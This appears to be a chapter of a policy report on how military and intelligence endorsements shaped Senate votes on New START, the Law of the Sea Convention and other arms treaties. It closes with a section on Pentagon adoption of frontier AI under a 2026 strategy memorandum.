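Defense Secretary Robert Gates explained the origin of the treaty's limits at a June 2010 hearing, published in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The New START and the Implications for National Security* (2011). A year-long review of nuclear policy had begun by determining how many warheads, missiles and bombers the country needed, and the negotiators started from the results. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that the chiefs had reviewed this analysis. Its recommendations then went to the American delegation as guidance on the three limits. Mullen had also attended two negotiating sessions and dealt directly with the head of Russia's general staff. He said the treaty had "the full support of your uniformed military". In 2025, Mullen signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI.

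In 1963 the chiefs formally assessed the treaty only after diplomats had finished the text, and in 1979 the defense secretary apparently kept their objections from the president. By 2010 the chiefs had helped choose the treaty's limits, so they were unlikely to testify against it. Their endorsement was therefore less useful as an independent check, but it was good evidence that the treaty left them the forces they wanted. Gates planned to keep 240 missiles on submarines, up to 420 on land and up to 60 bombers, without changing any bases. Those maximums add up to 720, so the Pentagon still had to cut about 20 missiles or bombers to meet the treaty's limit.

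The chiefs also protected a weapon the United States had not yet deployed. The Pentagon wanted non-nuclear weapons that could hit a target anywhere in the world within an hour, which it called conventional prompt global strike. Russia wanted to ban conventional warheads on long-range missiles. The Washington Times, citing a letter Mullen wrote in December 2010, reported that the chiefs had rejected a ban but agreed to count such warheads under the treaty's limits. A conventional warhead on an ordinary long-range missile would use up one of the 1,550 warheads the treaty allowed. The chiefs had conceded little, because the Pentagon was mainly developing warheads that glide through the upper atmosphere. Those would not count, and American negotiators had told the Russians so.

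Mullen wrote the letter on 20 December, the day John Kerry, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, requested it. Kerry read parts of it to senators at a closed briefing, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senate Support Builds for New START* (2010).

### Chilton's case for inspections

General Kevin Chilton, who commanded the country's nuclear forces as head of Strategic Command, gave senators a more practical reason to approve the treaty. In testimony quoted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), he said that without a treaty Russia could build whatever it liked and the United States would have "no insight into what they're doing". He called this "the worst of both possible worlds". His planners would have to guess the size of Russia's forces, and the United States might then build too little to be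 safe or pay for weapons it did not need.

Supporters of SALT II and the chemical weapons treaty had also argued that a treaty would help the agencies watch the other side. Chilton's version of the argument was more persuasive because the United States already had no inspections. In his letter, Mullen warned that American understanding of Russian forces would keep eroding, and that inspectors would need months to return even if the Senate approved the treaty the next day. *Senate Agrees to Proceed to Final Vote on New START* (Pellerin, 2010) also quotes his warning that watching Russia without inspectors would take scarce resources from other work. Defense officials said those resources were intelligence and surveillance then supporting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that from an intelligence perspective "we're better off with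 it."

Chilton compared New START with having no treaty at all. His argument does not show that New START's inspections were the best the United States could have obtained, or that they were good enough to catch cheating.

### What is public about the intelligence estimate

In June 2010 the intelligence agencies finished a National Intelligence Estimate on monitoring New START. Its text is secret, and much of what is public about it comes from Dianne Feinstein, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Feinstein (2010), in *New START Treaty*, told the Senate that her committee received the estimate on 30 June, held a hearing on it in July and then sent the agencies more than 70 written questions. None of the senior intelligence officials at the hearing disputed the estimate's judgements. She concluded from the estimate and other assessments that the agencies could monitor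 the treaty effectively.

At the hearing on 17 June, Levin pointed out that the intelligence estimate was not yet available and asked Mullen whether the treaty was verifiable. Mullen said it was. Intelligence officials had taken part throughout the negotiations, so he probably had a basis for his answer. But Senator John McCain, the committee's senior Republican, said he would be better able to judge this once Congress had the estimate.

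### Bond's objection

Christopher Bond of Missouri, the Republican vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, read the same classified material as Feinstein and reached the opposite conclusion. On 18 November he said that he had first been inclined to support the treaty but that classified intelligence had changed his mind (Bond, 2010, *New START Treaty*). He had "no doubt" that the United States could not reliably verify the limit of 1,550 warheads.

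Bond objected to how the treaty counted warheads. START had assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of what it carried, so satellites that could count missiles could largely check the total. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which satellites cannot see. The United States therefore depended on up to ten warhead inspections a year, which by Bond's figures would sample 2 to 3 percent of the Russian force. If inspectors found a missile with too many warheads, that would not prove that Russia had more than 1,550, and Russia could make some excuse.

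Ten inspections a year can still reveal widespread cheating. Russian officers had to tell the inspectors how many warheads each missile at a base carried before the inspectors chose one to examine, so a single wrong number would expose a false declaration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one Russian missile in ten secretly carried extra warheads. If the inspectors chose at random, the chance of finding at least one such missile in a year would be

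$$P = 1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

After three years and 30 inspections, the chance of detection would be about 96 percent. If only one missile in a hundred carried extra warheads, a year's inspections would probably miss the violation, but Russia would then be hiding very few warheads. Mark Kirk, an Illinois Republican, complained that inspecting all 800 permitted launchers would take more than 40 years, but a sample can reveal cheating long before that. His better objection was that Russia would have at least 24 hours' warning of each visit. The calculation assumes that Russia could not remove the extra warheads in that time.

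Bond was also right that New START had fewer alternatives to inspections. He said Russia had illegally obstructed American warhead inspections under START, which had mattered less because satellites could still check the count. Under New START, the same obstruction would leave the United States without its main source of evidence.

He also worried about breakout, in which Russia could add many warheads quickly, perhaps before the United States had adequate warning. Russia could test a missile with six warheads, deploy it with one and legally store the other five nearby. The treaty did not limit spare missiles either.

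### The replies to Bond

Feinstein addressed these objections on 15 December. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, compared with 28 under START, but Russia had half as many sites to inspect as in 1991, and some of the new inspections combined two of the old ones. Russia also had to give every missile a unique identifying code and report when a missile or warhead moved into or out of deployment. Critics regretted the loss of most telemetry from Russian missile tests. Feinstein answered that the United States had used telemetry under START to work out how many warheads a missile could carry, but no longer needed to because inspectors would count the actual warheads.

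She did not consider a Russian breakout "a credible concern". Russia's forces were already near or below the limits and had been shrinking for ten years. A secret build-up would risk discovery, Russia could withdraw from the treaty if it wanted more weapons, and American forces would deter Russia in any case. Her point about deterrence is stronger than the ten-year trend, which is weak evidence because a government that decided to cheat would be breaking with it.

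The State Department issued a rebuttal of Bond's speech. Its chief negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, had already testified in July that Russia had kept within START's central limits throughout, and that most disputes had been over how to carry out a complicated inspection system. The department assessed that even large-scale cheating would not affect the ability of American submarines and bombers to survive an attack and strike back. Bond asked what the treaty was worth if no amount of Russian cheating mattered.

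Chilton's testimony is probably the best answer to that question, because he valued the treaty for the information it would give his planners. Bond agreed that the United States could monitor Russia better with the treaty than without it, but thought some of the gains would be small. He wanted to get the information through a more modest agreement that required no cuts. But the George W. Bush administration had already suggested something similar, with voluntary exchanges of data and visits. Russia wanted a binding treaty, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee records that talks in 2007 and 2008 failed.

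The two senators read the same estimate but disagreed because they applied different standards. Bond asked whether the United States could confirm that Russia had no more than 1,550 warheads. In July, Levin asked Chilton whether he was confident that Russia could not gain a militarily significant advantage undetected, and Chilton said yes. Levin's test is close to Paul Nitze's standard of effective verification, and by that standard the treaty's supporters had the better argument.

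Breakout is the hardest case for them, because a country with warheads stored beside its missiles needs only the time it takes to load the warheads. But the United States was keeping the same option. Its land-based missiles and bombers could also carry more warheads than it planned to deploy on them. Levin told the Senate that leaving stored warheads unlimited was important to Chilton, so the American military wanted the gap in the treaty that Bond was objecting to.

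### The price of modernization

Gates had said in 2008, when he was Bush's defense secretary, that the United States could not reduce its stockpile and keep a credible deterrent without testing its weapons or modernizing them. Two Republican senators, Jon Kyl of Arizona and Bob Corker of Tennessee, quoted him when they set out their demands. Arms Control Today credits Kyl with leading the successful campaign against the test ban in 1999.

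They wanted more money for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads. It had $6.4 billion for weapons work in the 2010 fiscal year. In May 2010 the Obama administration gave Congress a plan to spend $80 billion on this work over ten years. Kyl and Corker (2010) objected in a 24 November memo to fellow Republicans, *Progress in Defining Nuclear Modernization Requirements*, that about $70 billion of this would only keep the existing laboratories and plants running. Half of the remaining $10 billion was to come from the Pentagon, and the other half from savings they doubted would appear.

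Republicans gained six Senate seats in the November elections. On 16 November Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty before the new Congress met, and a Senate staff member told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up". The next day the administration raised its ten-year plan to between $85.4 billion and $86.2 billion. It had already agreed to revise its budgets, so Kyl's statement cannot have been the only cause. Of the $4.1 billion added for the first five years, $1.1 billion was for contractors' pensions.

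Kyl and Corker welcomed the increase but also wanted earlier funding for two new plants that would handle plutonium and uranium, a letter from the Pentagon promising new nuclear-capable missiles and bombers, and assurances from the members of Congress who controlled the budget. On 1 December the directors of the three weapons laboratories, whose predecessors had been guarded about the test ban, wrote that the revised funding would let them meet their requirements.

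The assurances from Congress came on 16 December, when four senators, including Feinstein and the Republicans Thad Cochran and Lamar Alexander, wrote to Obama that they supported both the treaty and the money for modernization. They asked him to exempt the money from any future cap on non-defense spending. Obama replied on 20 December that he would treat it like defense spending and pursue the programmes "for as long as I am President". The next day, Alexander announced that he would vote for the treaty. He said that a smaller arsenal might amount to "a collection of wet matches" without modernization, and he had both letters printed in the Congressional Record.

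These were promises about American spending, like the safeguards of 1963, when the chiefs used a treaty vote to obtain commitments from the president. This time senators did most of the bargaining, and the Pentagon was happy to let them. Defense Secretary Gates told the Armed Services Committee that he had spent four springs trying to get this money from Congress, and he saw the treaty as "a vehicle to finally be able to get what we need".

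The bargaining between May and December added about 7 percent to the ten-year plan. The head of the nuclear security agency had testified that the investments were essential with or without the treaty, so Obama was largely promising to pay for things his own officials wanted.

### The conditions

The Foreign Relations Committee sent the treaty to the full Senate with 10 conditions, 3 understandings and 13 declarations. Senators put on record that the United States was committed to a robust programme for maintaining its warheads, as Levin explained in the debate (Congressional Record, *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation*, 2010), but the committee did not make the treaty's entry into force depend on a level of funding. The sixth condition required a report on conventional prompt global strike, which Obama delivered in February 2011 (*Letter to Senate Leadership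 on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*).

Johnny Isakson, a Georgia Republican, thanked the committee's leaders for working with him and others on amendments to the resolution. He said the amendments had settled the two contentious issues, missile defense and modernization.

### What the endorsement achieved

The Congressional Record (2010) shows that 32 senators voted against taking up the treaty on 15 December, and that four of them, Alexander, Cochran, Corker and Isakson, voted to end debate six days later. McCain and Lindsey Graham voted against ending debate after voting to take up the treaty. Kyl also voted against ending debate, so the modernization money helped win over at most one of the two men who had negotiated for it.

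The chiefs' position had not changed in those six days, and Mullen's letter repeated the support he had given in June. The money can't fully explain the four switches either, because Alexander and Cochran signed their letter supporting the treaty the day after they voted against taking it up. Their first vote may have been partly about the schedule, since many Republicans objected to debating a treaty in the last weeks of an outgoing Congress.

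The Congressional Record lists three absent senators, including Bond. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes and received 71. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298* shows that all 58 Democrats and independents voted yes, so the treaty needed seven Republican votes, and it received 13. Alexander's reasons for voting yes included the $85 billion, the inspections and the military's assurance that the treaty would not interfere with missile defense. He would have found it much harder to vote yes if Mullen had testified that 1,550 warheads were too few. The endorsement was probably necessary, and the margin was smaller than in 1963.

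The military's endorsement had little effect on the 26 senators who voted no. Dirk Jameson, a retired general and former deputy commander of the nuclear forces, said he was puzzled that so much military support "is ignored", in remarks collected by the Center for American Progress, which favored the treaty. When Russia signed the treaty, it stated that it might withdraw if American missile defenses grew enough to threaten its nuclear forces. Gates, Mullen and Chilton all testified that the treaty did not constrain missile defense, but Kirk and Bond feared that American politicians would hold back anyway to keep Russia from leaving. The military could not easily answer this argument, because generals can say what a treaty permits and what forces they need, but they have no special knowledge of how future presidents will respond to Russian pressure.

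Obama tried to answer this fear himself. On 18 December he wrote to Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, that he would do everything he could to deploy all four phases of a planned missile defense system in Europe. Kirk replied that if Obama meant it, the new defenses would drive Russia out of the treaty. McConnell and most other Republicans voted against ending debate.

### Expiry

New START expired in February 2026. As in the predicament Chilton described in 2010, no treaty now limits Russia's strategic forces or gives the United States the right to inspect them. The earlier gap lasted about a year, and the people who knew how to run inspections were still in government when it ended.

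The United States has since cut its government expertise in verification, which would be slow to rebuild. When Feinstein and Kyl visited the New START talks in Geneva in November 2009, they met American negotiators who had inspected Russian sites under START and the INF Treaty, and others who had hosted Russian inspectors at American bases. These negotiators had learned what an inspector needs to see and how a host can obstruct an inspection, and they used that experience to write New START's inspection rules. A government that wanted to inspect something new, such as the data centers used to train frontier AI, would have fewer such people to ask.

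## Limits of military advice: the Law of the Sea, the Mine Ban Treaty and the dismissals of 2025

The chiefs endorsed most arms treaties from 1963 to 2010 because they could accept the limits, often after obtaining something in return. They went further with the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, asking the Senate in 2012 to approve it because it would help them do their job. By mid-July of that year, 34 senators had declared their opposition, enough to block the treaty, and the full Senate has never voted on it.

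The Law of the Sea Convention sets rules for navigation, overflight, fishing and mining at sea. Negotiators finished the text in 1982, but President Reagan objected that it would harm American security and business, according to Brookings' *Outlaw of the Sea*. A 1994 agreement removed a provision that would have forced the transfer of seabed mining technology. By 2012, 162 countries had ratified the convention.

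### What the commanders asked for

General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified in favor of the Law of the Sea Convention in May 2012 alongside the secretaries of state and defense. Six more senior officers testified for it on 14 June, in a hearing printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Law of the Sea Convention* (2013). They were the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the Navy and Coast Guard, and the commanders responsible for the Pacific, North America and military transport. Five other commanders sent letters. John Kerry, the committee's chairman, said he could not remember so many top officers appearing before it at once.

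The United States already followed the convention's navigation rules as customary international law, which develops from what countries do and accept. The officers worried that customary law could change. China and other countries were claiming the right to restrict foreign military activity in their exclusive economic zones, which extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. The Navy contested such claims by sending ships and aircraft through the disputed areas. Senator Christopher Coons said the number of countries it challenged this way had tripled since 2006. Admiral Jonathan Greenert, the head of the Navy, thought joining would reduce the need for these operations but not end it.

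Richard Lugar, the committee's senior Republican, reminded his colleagues that the Senate had an "overwhelming presumption" in favor of giving military leaders the tools they asked for. He added that anyone who opposed the convention on national security grounds was in effect dismissing the judgement of officers who had commanded fleets.

### Why 34 senators refused

Senator James Inhofe asked the officers whether staying out of the convention would compromise the country's ability to use force or navigate. They agreed it would not, though Admiral James Winnefeld, the vice chairman, said it could in the future. Winnefeld had already acknowledged that the military had not had to forgo any operation because the United States was outside the convention. So a senator could believe everything the officers said and still conclude that voting no would do little immediate harm. In 1963, by contrast,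 the chiefs could have told the Senate that a treaty would endanger the country.

The officers also had trouble showing that the convention worked. China and the Philippines had both joined it, yet they were quarreling over the South China Sea. Senator James Risch asked for one dispute there that the convention had resolved, and none of the officers offered an example. Winnefeld answered that the convention was only a tool, and that smaller countries would feel more able to use it with American backing. That was plausible, but it was a prediction about diplomacy, and admirals have less authority on diplomacy than on what ships can do.

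Most of the opposition concerned matters even further from the officers' expertise. Under the convention, a country pays an international body a share of the value of oil and gas extracted more than 200 miles from its coast, rising to 7 percent after 12 years. Inhofe calculated that this would come to $70 billion on a trillion dollars of resources, and he called it a tax by a foreign authority. Winnefeld replied that companies were reluctant to drill there without the convention's legal protection, so the United States was not collecting that money. If it charged a royalty of 18.75 percent, it would still keep 11.75 percent after paying the 7 percent. Inhofe also feared that foreigners would use the convention's courts to sue the United States over climate change.

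The opponents' letter, reprinted in Vote Smart's *Letter to Harry Reid, Majority Leader of the United States Senate*, concentrated on sovereignty. Its 31 signatories wrote that the convention rested on assumptions "inconsistent with American values and sovereignty" and could subject the country to a "supranational government". They did not mention the officers' testimony. Lugar's warning about dismissing military judgement had little force against senators whose main objection was the loss of sovereignty.

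On 16 July three more Republicans brought the total to 34. One was Johnny Isakson, who had agreed to support New START in December 2010 after negotiating amendments. The other two, Rob Portman and Kelly Ayotte, wrote a joint letter accepting that the convention offered the Navy substantial benefits. According to Opinio Juris' *US Will Not Join the Law of the Sea Treaty* (2012), they argued that the United States could protect its navigation rights at least as well without it. Both were reportedly being considered for the Republican vice-presidential nomination. Heritage Action (2012), which led the conservative lobbying campaign, had argued that the country had "little to gain" and much to lose.

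Kennedy and Obama could offer doubtful senators money for tests, laboratories and warheads because those senators worried about American strength. This usual bargain was of little use for the Law of the Sea, since more ships would not have resolved an objection to international courts. Conditions could address some concerns about sovereignty. The Senate had required search warrants for some inspections under the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, and it could have declared military activities exempt from the Law of the Sea convention's courts. But the convention itself required the payments, and the Senate could not remove that obligation by declaration.

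A senator's declaration of opposition is weaker evidence than a vote. Kerry's office told The Washington Times (2012) that the count of opposed senators was "just a snapshot", and he had always planned to wait until after the November election. Some senators might have changed position, as four did over New START in six days. Still, no president since has secured enough votes. In July 2026 Russia's delegation to the convention's seabed authority was urging the United States to join, according to *Russia Calls on US to Join UN Convention on Law of Sea* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

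### The Mine Ban Treaty

Military opposition can stop a treaty much earlier. In 1997, a few months after the Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty, governments met in Oslo to finish a ban on antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. The United States joined the talks late and asked for two changes.

The United States wanted time to phase out its antipersonnel mines, including those in Korea, where American and South Korean troops faced more than a million North Korean soldiers. It also wanted to keep the self-deactivating antipersonnel mines that stopped enemy foot soldiers from clearing a path through its antitank minefields. Other governments refused because they thought these exceptions would gut the treaty, The Spokesman-Review reported.

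President Clinton announced on 17 September that he would not sign the Mine Ban Treaty. In the transcript kept by the American Presidency Project, he thanked the chiefs for changing their position three times to bring the country closer to the others, but said the safety of American troops was a line he could not cross. So the chiefs had bargained, as they had in 1963. The safeguards they sought then were ones a president could grant on his own authority, but this time they wanted exceptions written into the treaty, which nearly a hundred other governments would have had to accept.

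General James Hollingsworth, a former commander of American forces in Korea, disagreed with the chiefs about the military value of mines. He argued that mines would restrict the South Koreans' room to maneuver and called them a "game plan for disaster", according to The Intercept's *While Stockpiling Banned Landmines, U.S. Boasts About Its Record of Clearing Them* (2016). Clinton followed the advice of the serving officers, who would have had to fight the war.

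The chiefs endorsed the chemical weapons treaty and resisted the mine ban in the same year, under the same president. The answer to William Crowe's question about what the military would have to give up explains the difference well. The Pentagon was already destroying its chemical weapons, but it had thousands of mines in the ground in Korea and plans that relied on them.

Clinton then tried to remove the objection by ordering the Pentagon to develop alternatives to self-destructing mines by 2003 and to have alternatives ready in Korea by 2006. *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban*, from the military's news service DVIDS, adds that he appointed David Jones, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs during the SALT II debate, to advise him on the work. Leklem (1998) reported in *U.S. Pledges to Sign APL Ban; Lists Conditions to Be Met First* that the administration promised in May 1998 to sign by 2006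 if it found "suitable alternatives". The military would presumably have had a large say in what counted as suitable.

The United States did not sign the Mine Ban Treaty in 2006. In 2014 President Obama adopted its rules as American policy everywhere except the Korean Peninsula, according to the Stimson Center's *US Announces Important New Landmines Policy*. That kept the chiefs' main exception in place 17 years after the Oslo negotiations.

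### START III

The chiefs also made it harder to negotiate START III, a planned successor to START II. At Helsinki in 1997, Clinton and Russian president Boris Yeltsin agreed to aim for a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 deployed strategic warheads, a range the chiefs had approved after thorough analysis. Russia could not afford to maintain that many and later asked for 1,500. Clinton wanted Russia to amend the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, and a lower ceiling was one of the few things he could offer in exchange.

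On 23 May 2000, less than two weeks before Clinton was due in Moscow, the chiefs told the Senate Armed Services Committee that they supported the Helsinki range. Admiral Jay Johnson, the head of the Navy, said he was "quite uncomfortable" going outside it without further analysis. The Arms Control Association's *Joint Chiefs of Staff 'Uncomfortable' With Start III Reductions Below 2,000-2,500* says that John Warner, the committee's Republican chairman, had apparently called the hearing to prevent a deal on deeper cuts. A senator who expected to dislike a treaty could use the chiefs' testimony against it before there was a text to vote on.

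The chiefs complained that nobody had asked them to study lower warhead numbers, although Russia had been proposing them for several years. They did not say that 1,500 would always be too few. The last comparable review had taken more than a year, so by May 2000 Clinton had no time left for another. Ten years later, after such a review, the chiefs endorsed New START's limit of 1,550. The counting rules and the two arsenals had changed by then, but the comparison suggests that the chiefs' objection in 2000 was at least partly about the missing analysis.

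The chiefs' testimony weakened the START III offer, but the offer might have failed anyway, because Russia was resisting changes to the missile defense treaty and Clinton had only eight months left in office. With the Mine Ban Treaty, by contrast, Clinton himself gave the safety of the troops as his reason for refusing to sign.

### Treaties the Senate never sees

These cases make it harder to measure the chiefs' influence from Senate votes. If a president drops or rewrites a treaty because the chiefs object, the Senate never votes on the version they opposed. Because of this selection effect, the treaties that reach a vote are mostly ones the chiefs can accept.

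Suppose presidents consider 20 treaties, and the chiefs accept ten and oppose ten. Presidents send the Senate all ten that the chiefs accept but only one that the chiefs oppose. The Senate approves eight of the ten accepted treaties and rejects the one the chiefs opposed. Anyone who studied only the votes would learn almost nothing from the single treaty without an endorsement, and would miss the nine that the chiefs' opposition kept from reaching the Senate.

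The real record has the same gap. The chiefs endorsed the test ban of 1963, the INF Treaty, the chemical weapons treaty, the test ban of 1999 and New START, so none of these votes shows what the Senate does when they testify against a treaty. The judgement that their support was probably necessary in 1963 and 2010 therefore rests on reasoning about how particular senators would have voted without it.

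Selection can also make an endorsement look more powerful than it is. By the time the chiefs endorse a treaty, the president has usually changed it to suit them and has some reason to expect it to pass. The Senate might have approved Reagan's INF Treaty comfortably even if the chiefs had said nothing. Presidents also abandon treaties for reasons other than the chiefs' opposition. The complete test ban that the chiefs opposed in 1963, for example, also failed over inspections.

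### What survey experiments found

Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers decide at random who hears that the military supports a policy. In the summer of 2012, the political scientists James Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver surveyed 5,500 American adults about real and hypothetical uses of force abroad. According to Brookings' *Which Military Opinions To Listen To*, they told some people that military leaders favored the action, others that the same leaders opposed it, and a third group nothing about the military's view.

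A study published by the think tank CNAS (2013) found that military opposition reduced public support by 7 percentage points, while military endorsement raised it by only 3. Republicans responded most. The 3-point increase is not very reliable on its own. If the researchers had split the 5,500 respondents evenly into three groups and asked each person one question, chance alone could easily have produced a difference of about 3 points between two groups.

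The later and larger study is more reassuring. Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, drew on nearly 12,000 completed interviews and again found that military opposition moved people more than military support did. Their analysis suggests that military opinion works mainly by changing whether people see a mission as legitimate, and less by changing whether they expect it to succeed.

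That asymmetry fits the treaty record. The chiefs' objections hindered the mine ban and START III, while their enthusiasm was not enough to get the Law of the Sea ratified. But the experiments measured ordinary citizens' opinions about military action, where officers are the obvious experts. Senators deciding on a treaty can draw on staff, party leaders and months of testimony, and much of a treaty may lie outside military expertise.

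In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders (2016) ran nine survey experiments on issues including climate change, international institutions and the use of force. On the least polarized issues, any message could shift opinion, even one from a generic expert or an expert linked to the other party, but on the most polarized issues only messages attributed to a party had an effect. The Law of the Sea was probably highly polarized by 2012, since all 34 declared opponents were Republicans. A general's endorsement may therefore matter most before the parties have taken sides.

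In *Listening to the Generals*, Golby and his colleagues warned that political leaders who learned how useful military endorsements were would seek more of them and so politicize the armed forces. They still recommended more congressional oversight and more public testimony, which is valuable only if officers feel free to disagree with the president.

### The dismissals of 2025 and 2026

Senators had questioned whether officers could speak freely long before 2025, as Arlen Specter did with General Henry Shelton in 1999. In 2012 Inhofe told the six commanders that they naturally had to reflect the president's position because he was at the top of their chain of command. He suggested that they might change their minds after retiring, and produced a letter against the Law of the Sea convention from nine retired officers. Kerry had already asked each of the six whether anyone had ordered or coerced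 them to testify, and all said they were giving their own views. Lugar answered the objection better by arguing that Navy leaders had continued to support the convention long after leaving active service.

President Trump's second administration has given senators more reason to ask. *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026) lists the main departures. In February 2025 Trump replaced General Charles Brown as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Admiral Lisa Franchetti lost her post as head of the Navy the same day. General Timothy Haugh, the head of the NSA, followed in April, and Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, in August. General David Allvin of the Air Force announced that month that he would retire early, and General Randy George of the Army left abruptly in April 2026. Within 15 months, holders of four of the eight seats on the chiefs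 had left or announced they would leave before their terms ended.

In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed Mike Collins, the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy. The council coordinates National Intelligence Estimates.

The administration has given several reasons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Brown an "honorable man, not the right man for the moment". YouGov reported that in September 2025 he told an assembly of generals and admirals that he had fired officers who he believed had advanced earlier administrations' priorities, including diversity programmes. He also considers the senior ranks bloated and plans to cut the number of generals and admirals by a fifth by the start of 2027. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence. These reasons rest on a serious constitutional argument that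 an elected president is entitled to senior advisers he trusts to carry out his policies.

Critics answer that some officials lost their jobs after telling the president things he did not want to hear. Collins's council had contradicted Trump's claim that Venezuela's government directed a criminal gang. Kruse's agency had produced an early assessment that American air strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only months, when Trump was saying they had destroyed it. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the administration of treating intelligence as a loyalty test. The timing does not prove the motive, but other analysts would notice it.

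For treaties, the intelligence dismissals are probably more worrying than the military ones. Hegseth's stated complaints about the generals mostly concerned diversity policy and the number of senior officers, and none of the known cases involved advice on arms control. Collins and Kruse ran organizations that judge what foreign governments are doing, and the Senate needs those judgments to assess a treaty partner. During the INF debate, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency reportedly refused the defense secretary's request to lower his count of Soviet missiles. After the 2025 dismissals, a successor might find it harder to refuse such a request.

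In the most recent dismissal, in October 2026, Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's director of strategy, plans and policy. Wesley Clark held the same post when he testified on the START II treaty. Accounts of the reason differ. *Hegseth fires top planner on Joint Chiefs amid investigation* (Slayton and Nieberg, 2026) cites a defense official who said Sylvia was under investigation for giving information to the press, while Cook cites an anonymous source who blamed a lack of confidence. Sylvia's predecessor, Lieutenant General Joseph McGee, had left a little over a year earlier after reportedly clashing with Hegseth for months.

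Some officers still give unwelcome advice. Admiral Daryl Caudle, Franchetti's successor, warned Hegseth in an internal document that the Navy could not sustain its support for the war with Iran, according to a press report quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Military Brass Urge Against Iran War Extension*. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, also objected to the demands on his ships. But both were advising their superior in private. Leaks of such advice are a poor substitute for testimony, and the Senate needs officers who will disagree with the administration when a committee questions them.

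An endorsement is informative only if the officer might have withheld it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator thinks a treaty has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and that the chiefs would endorse a safe treaty 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one 30 percent of the time. After hearing an endorsement, the senator should think the treaty 75 percent likely to be safe. If fear of dismissal led the chiefs to endorse unsafe treaties 80 percent of the time, that figure would fall to 53 percent, barely above the original 50.

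No major arms control treaty has come to a vote since the dismissals, so it is unknown how far senators now discount military advice. Republicans and Democrats would probably discount it to different degrees. For most of the treaties since 1963, a Democratic president needed the chiefs to reassure Republicans. If Trump submitted a treaty, he would need votes from Democrats, who have the most reason to doubt officers he chose. Military endorsement may also sway the public less than it did in 2012, since a survey reported by Fox News found that only 49 percent of Americans had a great deal of confidence in the military, down 21 points from 2018.

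Senators who doubted the serving chiefs could turn to retired officers, as Helms and Biden did in 1999, but retired officers may not have seen the latest intelligence. Open opposition from a serving chief, though, would be more persuasive than it used to be, because after so many dismissals an officer who told the Senate that the president's treaty was unsafe would be risking his career.

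## How much the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies now rely on frontier AI

William Crowe said in 1997 that officers judging an arms treaty first ask what they would have to give up. Under a halt on frontier AI, the armed forces and intelligence agencies would keep the models they already run but give up the better ones they expect to get next. In 2026 they used AI to suggest targets in Iran, process secret reports and look for weaknesses in foreign computer networks, and most of this work could continue under a halt. But Pentagon policy is to deploy the latest models within 30 days of release, and the newest models have made a large difference in cyber operations.

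### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set out that policy in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum Hegseth sent to senior commanders on 9 January. He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what its makers and users intend, so Hegseth was asking the armed forces to field AI that might sometimes act in unintended ways.

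Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk. He argued that adversaries are adopting AI too, and that whoever learns fastest will win. That argument depends on the race continuing. If China stopped as well, and the United States could confirm it, moving slowly would carry less risk, but he did not discuss that possibility. He was also writing about using AI, and most of the obstacles he wanted to remove were internal, such as security approvals, testing rules and slow contracting.

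Several of Hegseth's orders depend on a steady supply of new models. The Pentagon's AI office must arrange for vendors' latest models to reach the troops within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as "a primary procurement criterion". A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. Hegseth also gave the department 180 days to put standard language allowing "any lawful use" into its AI service contracts.

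Some orders went to the officers whom the Senate would consult about a treaty. Each service chief had 30 days to appoint someone to lead AI integration, and the Joint Staff had to name a senior official to report to Hegseth on progress every quarter. A chief who testified about a halt would therefore be leading a service under orders to adopt AI faster. The chiefs of 1963 were in a comparable position. They wanted more nuclear tests but still endorsed a treaty that let them keep testing underground.

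The strategy lists seven "pace-setting projects". Agent Network develops AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) for everything from planning a campaign to striking a target. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into new American weapons "in hours not years". Others cover simulation, office work and new ways of fighting with and against AI. Some of these aims, especially Open Arsenal's, sound well beyond what the Pentagon could do with AI when Hegseth wrote the strategy, so he may have been counting on models that did not yet exist.

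A later naval strategy repeats his premise about speed and alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The strategy calls for running language models aboard warships, where they would have to keep working even if an enemy jammed communications.

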